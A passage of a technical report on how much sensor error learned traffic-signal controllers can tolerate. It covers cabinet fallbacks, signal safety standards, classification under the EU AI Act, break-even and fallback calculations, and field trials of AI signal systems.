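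If several detectors fail, or if the computer running the learned rule fails, the cabinet can return to actuated or fixed-time control. Fixed-time control needs no additional equipment. According to FHWA, an engineer can configure a modern actuated controller to run it by setting each maximum green to the desired length and placing a maximum recall on every phase.

Flashing operation guards against faults in the signals themselves. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red on all approaches after a malfunction, so that every driver has to stop. California's rules, in Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), require a separate flashing mechanism that keeps working even if a technician removes the controller and the monitor. They also allow flashing yellow for the main street and flashing red for the others, where drivers must then find a gap in traffic.

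Flashing is a poor response to a failed camera, because it removes the separation between streams of traffic to fix an efficiency problem. The change to flashing also carries some risk. A scheduled change must show drivers a yellow before any red, but a conflict monitor may start the flashing at any moment, so a driver approaching a green could suddenly face a flashing red. A learned controller whose faulty requests kept tripping the monitor would therefore be dangerous even if the monitor worked perfectly. The cabinet should discard such requests before they reach the lamps.

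The return to normal service also follows a fixed order. In California, it must begin with a green for the main street, and if the signals were flashing all red, at least six seconds of steady red should come before that green. The learned rule must wait for this sequence to finish, and by then its memory of earlier readings may be out of date.

### What the US and European standards require

NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), usually called TS 2, is the American manufacturers' standard for signal cabinets. A TS 2 monitor, also called a malfunction management unit, must react to conflicting greens within about half a second. The standard's newer design links the controller and the monitor through a fast data channel so they can compare the intended signals with those on the street. Another design keeps the connectors of the older TS 1 standard. WSDOT, Washington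 State's transportation department, treats the monitor's various names as synonyms in its test method.

In Europe, CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), also known as EN 12675, covers functional safety, meaning the safety that depends on equipment doing its job correctly. It lists four hazards to consider:

- the controller fails to show a red
- it shows green to conflicting traffic
- it shows signals in the wrong order
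- it times them wrongly

If a fault makes safe operation uncertain, the controller must leave normal operation and either flash yellow or turn the signals off. Each country chooses which classes of requirement apply on its roads. CEN confirmed the standard in July 2024, so the 2017 text remains current.

Its electrical counterpart is EN 50556. iTeh Standards' *Road traffic signal systems* requires designers to examine every way the system can fail. Dangerous signals must not occur in normal operation, and if a fault causes them, the system must detect and stop them. A controller has to reach a safe state before its supply voltage falls too low for the monitoring to work. A dip in the supply of less than 20 milliseconds must not disturb the signals, but after one longer than 100 milliseconds the system has to turn them off and restart in the proper sequence.

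The four hazards do not include a missed vehicle, but the list is not exhaustive, and EN 12675 has a clause on faults of external inputs. EN 50556 counts push buttons, vehicle detectors and pedestrian detectors as parts of the signal system, so a designer can't leave a detector out of the failure analysis just because another company made it. If a missed pedestrian can lead to a dangerous signal, the analysis has to cover that case.

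EN 50556 also divides a junction's stored data into safety data, which directly affect the safety of road users, and other data, which can change without causing unacceptable danger. Yellow times are clearly safety data, but the parameters of a learned rule could be either. One way to decide is to imagine that the trained network sends random requests. If the cabinet still keeps every road user acceptably safe, the parameters are not safety data. But if those requests could end a green in front of fast trucks or leave a slow pedestrian in the road, the designer can't claim that the learned rule affects only efficiency.

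### Failures per hour and missed vehicles per hundred

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that perform a safety function. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures, and the limits depend on how often the function is needed. A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working when needed or otherwise puts the equipment in a hazardous state.

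| Level | Needed more than once a year, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 to 0.01% |

Siemens advertises signal heads and controllers that meet SIL 3, which limits dangerous failures to 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that limit, a city with 1,000 junctions would average about 0.9 dangerous failures a year (1,000 × 8,760 hours × 10⁻⁷).

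It is tempting to place a detector with a 1% miss rate in the right-hand column and call it SIL 1 or 2. That would be wrong, because a busy detector has to work many times an hour. To get a rate per hour, one has to multiply the chance of a miss, p, by the number of times per hour, d, that safety depends on the detector:

$$\text{dangerous misses per hour}=d\,p$$

If a camera counts vehicles for a learned controller and misses 10% of the 1,000 that pass each hour, it makes 100 errors an hour. If the controller uses the count only to choose the phase, and the cabinet makes every possible choice safe, none of these errors is dangerous and d is zero.

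A pedestrian detector that gives slow walkers more time to cross might miss only 1% of them. If four slow walkers cross every hour, it fails to extend the clearance 0.04 times an hour, which is 4,000 times the loosest SIL 1 limit. Most of these misses would do no harm, because drivers usually notice a person in front of them. An engineer can allow for that when choosing the required SIL, but can't count it toward the detector's own reliability.

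To meet the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the detector could miss at most one slow pedestrian in 400,000. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, showing this would take 1.2 million slow pedestrians without a miss, or 34 years of testing around the clock. Giving everybody a longer clearance is much easier than proving that a camera is this good.

A failure rate per hour suits hardware that breaks at random. An ISO document on calculating such rates for machinery assumes that they stay constant and leaves users to verify this for their system. A camera that misses people in fog or in dark clothing hasn't broken down, and its miss rate changes with the weather. Errors in a trained network also repeat whenever similar conditions return. EN 50556 treats all software errors as systematic in this sense, and IEC 61508 addresses systematic errors through rules on how engineers specify, write and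 test software. A failure rate per hour for the camera's circuit board therefore doesn't measure how often its software overlooks a pedestrian.

### Danger behind a correct signal

Suppose a road has a 4.6-second yellow, designed for 80 km/h, and the signal turns yellow when a car at 100 km/h is 140 metres away. Under the assumptions of the yellow formula, the driver needs 154 metres to stop comfortably but can cover only 129 metres before the red, so a driver who keeps going reaches the stop line 0.4 seconds into the red. The car is in what engineers call a dilemma zone. Even at the design speed, drivers roughly 2.5 to 5.5 seconds from the stop line make different choices, so one may brake while the driver behind expects to continue.

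On fast roads, engineers place detectors well upstream of the intersection to hold the green until approaching vehicles have passed. FHWA's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) notes that state highway departments use this arrangement on rural high-speed roads to help prevent red-light-running crashes. A missed call removes this protection because the controller registers a gap in traffic where there is none. False calls can also remove it by extending the green to its maximum, at which point the green ends even if a vehicle is approaching.

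Even with perfect detectors, a learned controller may remove the protection. If it observes only lane counts near the stop line, those counts don't include a truck 140 metres away. Decision flips increase the exposure because each unnecessary switch ends another green. With 600 vehicles an hour in a lane, an average of half a vehicle is at any moment in the three-second zone where some drivers stop and others continue. If greens end at random moments, 60 endings an hour instead of 40 expose ten more drivers an hour in that lane. Conventional advance detection can prevent this only if the cabinet is allowed to delay the learned controller's request until the zone is clear.

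Crash studies suggest that signal timing at the end of green affects safety. Retting, Chapline and Williams (2002), in *Changes in Crash Risk Following Re-timing of Traffic Signal Change Intervals*, randomly assigned 122 junctions to a treatment or control group, then adjusted the yellow and all-red times at treated sites that didn't meet a proposed standard. Over three years, injury crashes fell by 12% and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists by 37%, relative to the control group. The study changed the timing, not the detectors, so it supports strict limits in the cabinet more directly than it supports any particular detector accuracy.

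*In-Service Evaluation of a Detection-Control System for High-Speed Signalized Intersections* (Zimmerman and Bonneson, 2005) covers a system in Texas that measures the speed and length of each approaching vehicle and looks for the best moment to end the green. The study found 58% fewer red-light violations and 39% fewer severe crashes, though the crash figure is less certain because severe crashes are rare. Detector failures would presumably reduce these benefits, but the study did not measure crashes at different levels of detector error, so its results don't establish a tolerable miss rate.

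Pedestrians face a similar problem when their crossing time depends on a detector. The 2009 US manual allowed engineers to calculate the clearance time from the ordinary walking speed if a detector extended it for people who needed longer. On the 17-metre crossing above, someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs 21 seconds. If the detector misses this person, and a three-second buffer follows the 16-second clearance, traffic can start while the pedestrian is still almost two metres from the kerb, even though the signals have followed every timing rule.

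Cyclists can run out of time in the same way. Under California guidance, a cyclist starting from rest needs six seconds, plus the time to ride the width of the junction and another 1.8 metres at 4.5 metres per second. Crossing a 24-metre junction therefore takes nearly 12 seconds. If the controller mistakes the cyclist for a car, a four-second minimum green, a 3.5-second yellow and one second of all-red give the cyclist only 8.5 seconds. The cyclist would still have about 15 metres to go when the cross street's signal turns green.

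Long waits create danger indirectly. The *Highway Capacity Manual* (2000), a standard American reference, warns that pedestrians grow impatient and take more risks after waiting about 30 seconds. A push button that fails to register a call can easily make them wait longer than that. Drivers and riders whom the detectors miss may have no lawful way to proceed.

Some laws address this last error, the missed call, for cyclists and motorcyclists but not for drivers of ordinary cars. California's vehicle code requires new traffic-actuated signals, and those with replaced loops, to detect bicycles and motorcycles as far as is feasible. Illinois instead lets a cyclist or motorcyclist outside its largest city go through a red that hasn't changed for at least two minutes, after yielding to other traffic. This shifts responsibility for a safe crossing to the person the detector missed.

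### Current guidance on AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which predates modern neural networks, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above in its tables of software methods. This makes it hard to certify a neural network that decides how long a pedestrian needs to cross. It does not rule out a learned controller that only chooses between safe phases, because that choice is not a safety function.

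In 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*, gave more specific guidance, classifying an AI component by its relation to the safety function. A network that decides when pedestrians have finished crossing would be part of that function. A learned phase selector behind an independent cabinet would not, but it could still affect the function indirectly, for example by making the safety equipment act more often. A component falls into the least demanding category only if the designers have separated it from the safety function well enough to exclude any influence.

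Many learned signal controllers probably belong in the category of indirect influence. They can't shorten a yellow, but they decide how many yellows there are and what traffic is approaching when each one starts. Such a controller may therefore cause harm even if it can't create conflicting greens.

The report also covers whether engineers can examine the AI technology with existing safety methods. Where they can't do so fully, they need additional measures. For a signal, the simplest is a conventional program that checks each request against fixed rules, since an engineer can test it without explaining the neural network. Because the document is a technical report, its advice isn't binding. ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, to develop that advice into requirements.

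IEC 61508 concentrates on equipment that malfunctions. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as a camera blinded by the sun. It doesn't apply to signals, but its approach fits the pedestrian example well. Engineers following it look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test them separately and search for unknown ones.

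### Is a learned signal controller high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which Annex III says include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A neural network that chooses signal phases is almost certainly an AI system under the Act, but whether it is a safety component is disputed. Conventional actuated control, which follows rules written entirely by people, normally falls outside the Act even if it uses the same faulty detectors.

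The argument for high-risk status depends on the definition adopted in 2024, which covers components that perform a safety function and components whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second part could cover a learned controller even if it has no protective purpose. A faulty rule endangers people, even though the signals are lawful, if it repeatedly ends greens in front of fast vehicles or leaves pedestrians waiting until they cross on red.

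The case against it draws on recital 55, an explanatory passage of the Act, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls. A phase selector is nearly the opposite, because the junction needs something to choose phases and the choice serves traffic flow. The signal controller and the conflict monitor provide the protection. A recital guides the interpretation of the Act but can't override its articles, so the wider definition still counts against this reading.

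The case against high-risk status looks stronger for a controller that only chooses among phases, behind an independent cabinet with its own dilemma-zone protection and generous pedestrian times. The case becomes weak if the network can extend or shorten a pedestrian clearance, or if the city removes conventional protection on a fast road because the learned rule is supposed to replace it. A camera program that recognises slow pedestrians and holds traffic for them is more clearly a safety component than the phase selector is. One junction could therefore have a high-risk detector and a learned controller that isn't high-risk.

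If the controller is high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the supplier must state the controller's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings, which would cover detectors that fail or misread. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, and the fallbacks to recall and fixed-time control would fit.

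Article 15 also requires designers of systems that keep learning after installation to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This matters for signals because a camera that undercounts one queue, as in the earlier example, produces a wrong reward that trains the controller to neglect that approach. The cybersecurity duties include protection against manipulated inputs, which would include false reports from connected vehicles.

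The Act sets no maximum percentage of missed vehicles. What is "appropriate" depends on the system's purpose, so a supplier would need to justify a figure for a particular use. Detector accuracy of 98% would not be enough by itself, because Article 15 covers the performance of the AI system as well as the quality of its readings.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including road traffic, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product-safety laws. The requirements of EN 12675 and EN 50556 don't depend on either date or on how the dispute over classification ends.

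## How can a city work out the error its controller must tolerate?

Neither the AI Act nor the signal standards specifies how much detector error a learned controller must tolerate, so a city has to work this out for each junction. It can do so in four steps: decide what the controller must achieve, list the errors to expect from the detectors, measure how the controller responds to each, and decide when to fall back to conventional control. The arithmetic is simple, but good inputs are hard to find. The teams that have deployed learned controllers on real streets have published almost nothing about sensor faults.

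### Three separate requirements

For average delay, a reasonable requirement is that the learned controller does no worse over a year than the best conventional controller the junction could use, given the same faulty readings. The baseline matters in field tests too. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes a test in Birmingham, Michigan, where Henry Liu's timing tool cut time at junctions by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%. Liu gives little weight to these figures because the town had fixed-time signals based on old traffic counts.

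Average delay can stay low even when a few people wait a very long time. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour use a junction, 20 of them from a side street whose detector has failed. If each of those 20 vehicles waits an extra ten minutes, average delay rises by only 6 seconds. A controller that saves everyone else 10 seconds would still pass the first requirement, so the city also needs a limit on the longest wait for any movement, such as 150 seconds.

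The controller can't enforce this limit with the detector that failed. Müller and Sabatelli give their controller the longest waiting time in each lane and penalise long waits in the reward. But in their picture from the Lemgo junction's camera on a rainy night, the software has failed to detect a car, so that car has no recorded waiting time. A timer that starts when a movement's green ends works even if the camera detects nothing. If serving an empty side street takes 10 seconds, doing so every 150 seconds uses about 7% of the junction's time.

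Safety-relevant detection needs its own requirement, because time saved by drivers can't make up for a missed pedestrian. Pradhan's *Why Traffic Signals Need Richer Detection Inputs* describes Roundabout, a commercial system that uses the same detection to extend the all-red for cyclists, protect pedestrians on crossings and keep drivers out of the dilemma zone. Each of these functions needs a separate limit on dangerous misses per hour. If a city can't verify that the detector meets the limit, it should lengthen the ordinary timings instead.

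### Testing one error at a time

The list of expected errors should give the type of each error, how much of the year it affects, how long it lasts and which detectors it affects at the same time. The city can find the outages in its repair logs and use field tests to measure false and missed calls in each kind of weather. An engineer can simulate an entry like "camera 3 undercounts the left-turn lane by 30% on wet nights, about 200 hours a year", but not one like "camera 3 is 97% accurate".

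The engineer then simulates the errors separately before combining them. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) is a useful example. It tests a controller that combines detector data with reports from connected vehicles, and separately varies the share of junctions with detectors, the rate of missed detections and the share of connected vehicles. Adding detectors at only 10% of junctions slightly reduced average delay compared with using connected-vehicle data alone.

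The simulated errors also need to resemble real ones. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) simulates a junction in Singapore controlled by I-SIG, which is adaptive but not learned. In most scenarios, average delay was substantially higher with a realistic model of what lidar detects than with simplified sensing. A city that tested only with simplified sensing would have overestimated the system's benefit.

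Such tests can show where a learned controller loses its advantage. Al Rafi and colleagues added random noise to the readings at the Tempe junction and measured average travel time under ordinary PressLight and two conventional controllers.

| Noise level | PressLight | Max-pressure | Fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 157 | 164 | 198 |
| 5 | 159 | 160 | 198 |
| 10 | 171 | 158 | 198 |
| 20 | 191 | 162 | 198 |

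Max-pressure control outperforms PressLight just above noise level 5, but fixed-time control still performs worse than PressLight at level 20. A city that requires PressLight only to match fixed-time control can therefore tolerate at least four times as much noise as one that requires it to match max-pressure control. The max-pressure figures come from single runs, so the exact crossover is uncertain.

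Average results can hide occasional breakdowns, so the engineer should repeat each test many times. By the 3/n rule, 60 independent runs without a breakdown put the chance of a breakdown in any one run below 5%.

### The break-even

Suppose the learned controller saves G seconds per vehicle when the sensors work and costs H seconds when they don't, both relative to conventional control under the same conditions. If f is the faulty share of time, the average saving is

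$$(1-f)\,G-f\,H$$

This is positive only if

$$f<\frac{G}{G+H}$$

If a learned controller saves 10 seconds over conventional control when the sensors work and loses 30 when they are faulty, the city can tolerate faults up to 10/40, or 25%, of the time. Above that limit, conventional control would do better on average.

Strictly, f should be the share of vehicles that arrive during a fault. If low sun blinds a camera for 10% of the hours in a year, but those hours carry 20% of the traffic, f is 20%.

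A city can estimate G from a simulation of its own junction or, less reliably, from published results. Kwesiga and colleagues reported savings of 11 to 32% against actuated control, which would be 4 to 13 seconds at a junction where drivers lose 40 seconds on average. If H is 30 seconds, the limit on f is between 13 and 30%.

Few studies give enough data to calculate both G and H, but *FuzzyLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. It reports simulations of 14 controllers with perfect readings and with Gaussian noise. The next table uses its travel times to calculate what share of the time the noise could be present before each learned controller lost its advantage.

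| Learned controller and traffic data | Saving against max-pressure, no noise | Loss against max-pressure, with noise | Limit against max-pressure | Limit against fixed-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient-MPLight, Jinan 1 | 2.7 s | 187 s | 1.4% | 69% |
| Advanced-CoLight, Jinan 3 | 11 s | 32 s | 26% | None |
| Advanced-CoLight, Hangzhou 2 | 30 s | 43 s | 41% | 95% |
| CoLight, Jinan 1 | −8 s | 42 s | Always worse | None |
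| FuzzyLight, Jinan 1 | 19 s | −48 s | None | None |

"None" means that the learned controller still performed better when noise was present all the time. For Efficient-MPLight on Jinan 1, the limit is 69% against a timetable but only 1.4% against max-pressure control. The 1.4% is doubtful because a saving of 2.7 seconds is no larger than the variation between runs.

FuzzyLight has no limit in this test partly because it includes a noise filter, while max-pressure control apparently received the noisy readings directly. A fairer comparison would give both controllers the same filter.

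### Why large junctions need more reliable detectors

A junction has more faulty time than any one of its detectors. If n detectors fail independently and each works a share q of the time, all of them work together

$$q^n$$

of the time. Sixteen detectors that each work 99% of the time all work together 85% of the time. At 97% each, the figure is 61%, so at least one is faulty 39% of the time. With the 25% limit from the example, the first junction passes and the second fails, although each detector differs by only two percentage points.

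The last column of the next table gives the average repair time at which the junction just meets the 25% limit, if a detector works for five years on average before it fails.

| Detectors | All working, 99% each | All working, 97% each | Availability each needs | Longest average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 93.1% | 136 days |
| 8 | 92% | 78% | 96.5% | 67 days |
| 16 | 85% | 61% | 98.2% | 33 days |
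| 40 | 67% | 30% | 99.3% | 13 days |

A city that takes two months to repair a loop could therefore justify this learned controller at a junction with eight detectors but not at one with sixteen. A public works department can act on a repair-time limit more easily than on an accuracy figure, because it controls its own repair times.

Detectors that share a power supply or a data link don't fail independently. If all sixteen were available 97% of the time and always failed together, at least one would be faulty only 3% of the time, but H would be much larger because the controller would lose every reading at once.

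The calculation also treats one dead detector as if it were as bad as five. If the engineer has measured the response to each fault, a more exact sum is possible:

$$\text{average saving}=\sum_i p_i\,g_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of time the junction spends in condition i, and gᵢ is the saving in that condition, which is negative for a loss. At 97% availability, sixteen detectors all work 61.4% of the time, exactly one is out 30.4% of the time, and two or more are out 8.2% of the time. Suppose the learned controller saves 10 seconds when all the detectors work, saves 2 seconds with one out, and loses 30 seconds with two or more out. The average saving is 6.1 + 0.6 − 2.5 = 4.3 seconds. The junction failed the simple test but passes this one, because the controller still saves time with one detector out, which is the most common fault.

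### When to fall back

The break-even assumes that the learned controller keeps running throughout each fault. If monitoring software switches the junction to conventional control, the loss stops. Let d be the share of a fault's duration that passes before the switch, u the share of faults the monitor never notices, and a the share of healthy time lost to false alarms. The average saving becomes

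$$(1-f)(1-a)\,G-f\,\big[u+(1-u)\,d\big]\,H$$

The table shows the result in seconds per vehicle for G = 10 and H = 30. Each row adds a condition to those in the row above.

| Monitoring | Faulty 15% of the time | Faulty 39% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | −5.6 |
| Switches after 1% of each fault | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Also loses 5% of healthy time to false alarms | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Also never notices 20% of faults | 7.1 | 3.4 |

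One percent of an 18-day fault is about four hours, so the monitor doesn't need to react within seconds to recover most of the loss. Faults it never detects cause more loss than a short delay in detection. A dead loop is therefore a smaller problem than a camera that always undercounts one lane but sends plausible numbers.

The more often sensors fail, the more false alarms a city can accept from the monitor. In the example with faults 15% of the time, the monitor could wrongly suspend the learned controller for about half the time the sensors are working before the city would do better without a monitor. With faults only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 3%. A well-maintained junction therefore needs a monitor less prone to false alarms than a neglected junction does.

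The same reasoning gives a trigger for the switch. If the probability that a fault is present is p, continuing with the learned controller saves (1 − p)G − pH on average, compared with zero for conventional control. The cabinet should switch when

$$p>\frac{G}{G+H}$$

which is 25% in the example. It shouldn't wait until a fault is certain, because a missed fault costs three times as much as a false alarm.

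For a lane that has gone silent, this rule gives a time limit. Suppose vehicles arrive at random at a rate λ and the detector fails at an average rate μ. After a time t without a report, the odds that the detector has died are about (μ/λ)(e^{λt} − 1) to 1. The switch should come when these odds reach G/H, so

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{G\,\lambda}{H\,\mu}\right)$$

If a detector fails once in two years on average, the limit is about four minutes in a lane with 200 vehicles an hour and two and a half hours in a lane with four vehicles an hour. The limit depends only weakly on H. Halving H to 15 seconds adds just 12 seconds in the busy lane, so a rough estimate of H is enough here.

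This trigger is for efficiency only. When a detector that protects pedestrians or cyclists may have failed, the cabinet should switch to longer clearance times at once, even if the probability of a fault is far below 25%. If only one lane's detector has stopped reporting vehicles, recall on that lane may be enough, and it keeps the learned controller's savings on the other approaches.

### Learned controllers on live streets

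Field data could show whether values such as 10 and 30 seconds are realistic. Müller and Sabatelli wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet deployed a learned signal controller. Several teams have since reported using one, but none has published the data needed to calculate H.

FuzzyLight had the largest of these trials by number of junctions. Li and colleagues ran it for three months at 22 junctions in two Chinese cities, using radars and cameras. A fixed rule gives the next green to the phase with the most waiting vehicles, and a trained neural network decides only how long the green lasts, between a set maximum and a minimum that allows for pedestrians.

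FuzzyLight divides each lane into 8-metre cells and marks each cell 1 if a vehicle is waiting there and 0 if not. The sensor sends combinations of these values, and the receiver looks for the pattern with the fewest vehicles that fits them within a set tolerance. This technique, compressed sensing, removes noise added during transmission. It can't recover a car that the camera missed, because that car's cell is already 0 when the data leave the sensor.

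The trial compared FuzzyLight with one month of timings set by experts. The table gives the changes in throughput and in the average number of stops.

| Time of day | City 1: throughput, stops | City 2: throughput, stops |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | +36%, −46% | +24%, −38% |
| Normal daytime | +22%, −11% | +37%, −4% |
| Off-peak | +3%, −48% | +5%, −50% |

The abstract claims a 48% gain in efficiency, which matches the fall in off-peak stops in City 1 but not the results as a whole. The throughput figures are hard to interpret because a signal can't serve more vehicles than arrive. In City 2, daytime throughput rose by 37% while stops hardly changed. Unless the old timings left long queues all day, more traffic must have arrived during the FuzzyLight months. Keeping a few junctions on the old timings throughout would have shown how much of the change came from demand.

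Li and colleagues did not publish delays, so the trial gives no value for G. They mention that weather and network problems can delay or disconnect real sensors, and that the authorities insisted on resistance to noise, but they report no record of faults during the three months and ran their noise tests in simulation. They also measured the field results themselves. The later hardware test of MDRC, which used FuzzyLight at a real junction for nine hours, also had no reported sensor faults.

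Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, describe a language model that plans signals at ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city. They say safety rules and regulation make direct, fully online control infeasible. Instead, another program forecasts the next day's traffic from 30 days of data, the language model drafts a timing plan, and human experts approve it. The language model makes immediate changes only during incidents, under supervision.

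This design makes the system much less sensitive to sensor faults. A camera that fails at 5 pm doesn't change that evening's plan, and one day of bad readings makes up only a thirtieth of the data used for the next forecast. But the plan can't respond to an ordinary surge in traffic either, so the city loses some of the benefit of live detection.

Zou and colleagues alternated weekly between their system and manual control for six weeks. In weekday evening peaks, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9.3%) and the longest queue fell by 4.4%. Alternating weeks is a better design than FuzzyLight's because a gradual change in traffic affects both systems. But with only about three weeks of each, a few unusual evenings could account for part of the difference. Zou and colleagues report no sensor faults, and they evaluated their own system.

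San Anselmo, California, has used Roundabout's system at its busiest junction, the Hub, since August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the system tracks road users in three dimensions, runs up to ten traffic simulations a second and chooses from a set of permitted signal plans. This description doesn't show that the system has a trained decision rule, so it may not be a learned controller in the strict sense. But it depends just as much on accurate detection, because each simulation starts from the detected positions.

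The department reports that time spent at the junction fell by about 30%, saving drivers a combined 91 hours. Particle.news' *San Anselmo Expands AI Traffic Signals Townwide After Early Gains* describes savings of about this size as daily estimates by the vendor and the town, which a consultant is due to check as the system expands to all 12 of the town's signals. If 40,000 vehicles a day use the Hub, 91 hours a day is about 8 seconds per vehicle, close to the 10 seconds in the example. The traffic figure is an assumption, and no published fault data are available to estimate H.

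A pilot on Highway 68 in California may eventually supply some data on sensor faults. Gadget Review's *California Highway 68 Gets AI Traffic Control in $1.2M Pilot* mentions that Caltrans is watching for sensor failures. To be useful to other cities, the results would need to include when each fault started and ended, how long it took to notice, the mode the signal was in and the delay on each approach. Most signal systems could log the first three automatically. Delay has to be measured from a source that doesn't depend on the faulty detector, such as travel times from phones.

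### Is a universal threshold defensible?

A single rule, such as requiring every detector to be 95% accurate, would be much simpler. A city could apply it before knowing G or H, which is useful because cities often buy detectors years before they choose a controller. It would also suit small towns, which may have nobody who can run the simulations. A common figure lets a vendor test a product once for many buyers, and it gives designers of learned controllers a known range of errors to train for. Müller and Sabatelli, for example, trained with cameras that missed up to 6% of vehicles, so a detector that misses 5% would be within that range.

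But 95% can describe very different faults. A camera that misses a random one in twenty vehicles in every lane will seldom change which queue looks longest. A junction with twenty lanes and one permanently dead detector also has 95% of its detectors working, yet a controller without a timer may never serve that detector's lane. If 95% means the share of time that each detector works, sixteen detectors that fail independently will all be working at once only 44% of the time, and the junction in the break-even example fails badly.

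Controllers also differ too much in their sensitivity to sensor error for one figure to suit them all. At Tempe, raising the noise from level 3 to level 20 increased ordinary PressLight's sim-to-real gap in travel time from 14 to 48 seconds. With domain randomisation, the gap stayed between 16 and 20 seconds at every level. *CoordLight* likewise reports only a gradual decline in performance as position errors grow, with no sharp limit. The same detector could therefore be good enough for one controller but not for another at the same junction.

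For safety functions, 95% is far too low. In the earlier pedestrian example, even a detector that missed 1% of slow walkers exceeded the loosest SIL 1 limit by a factor of 4,000.

The arguments for a universal figure justify a minimum standard for buying detectors, with separate limits for missed and false calls in each lane and each kind of weather. But a controller may still perform poorly with a detector that just meets the standard. A city could still make the controller's contract uniform by requiring the same test instead of the same error figure. Every bidder would run its controller and well-tuned actuated control on the same list of local faults, and would have to meet the same limits on average delay and longest wait.
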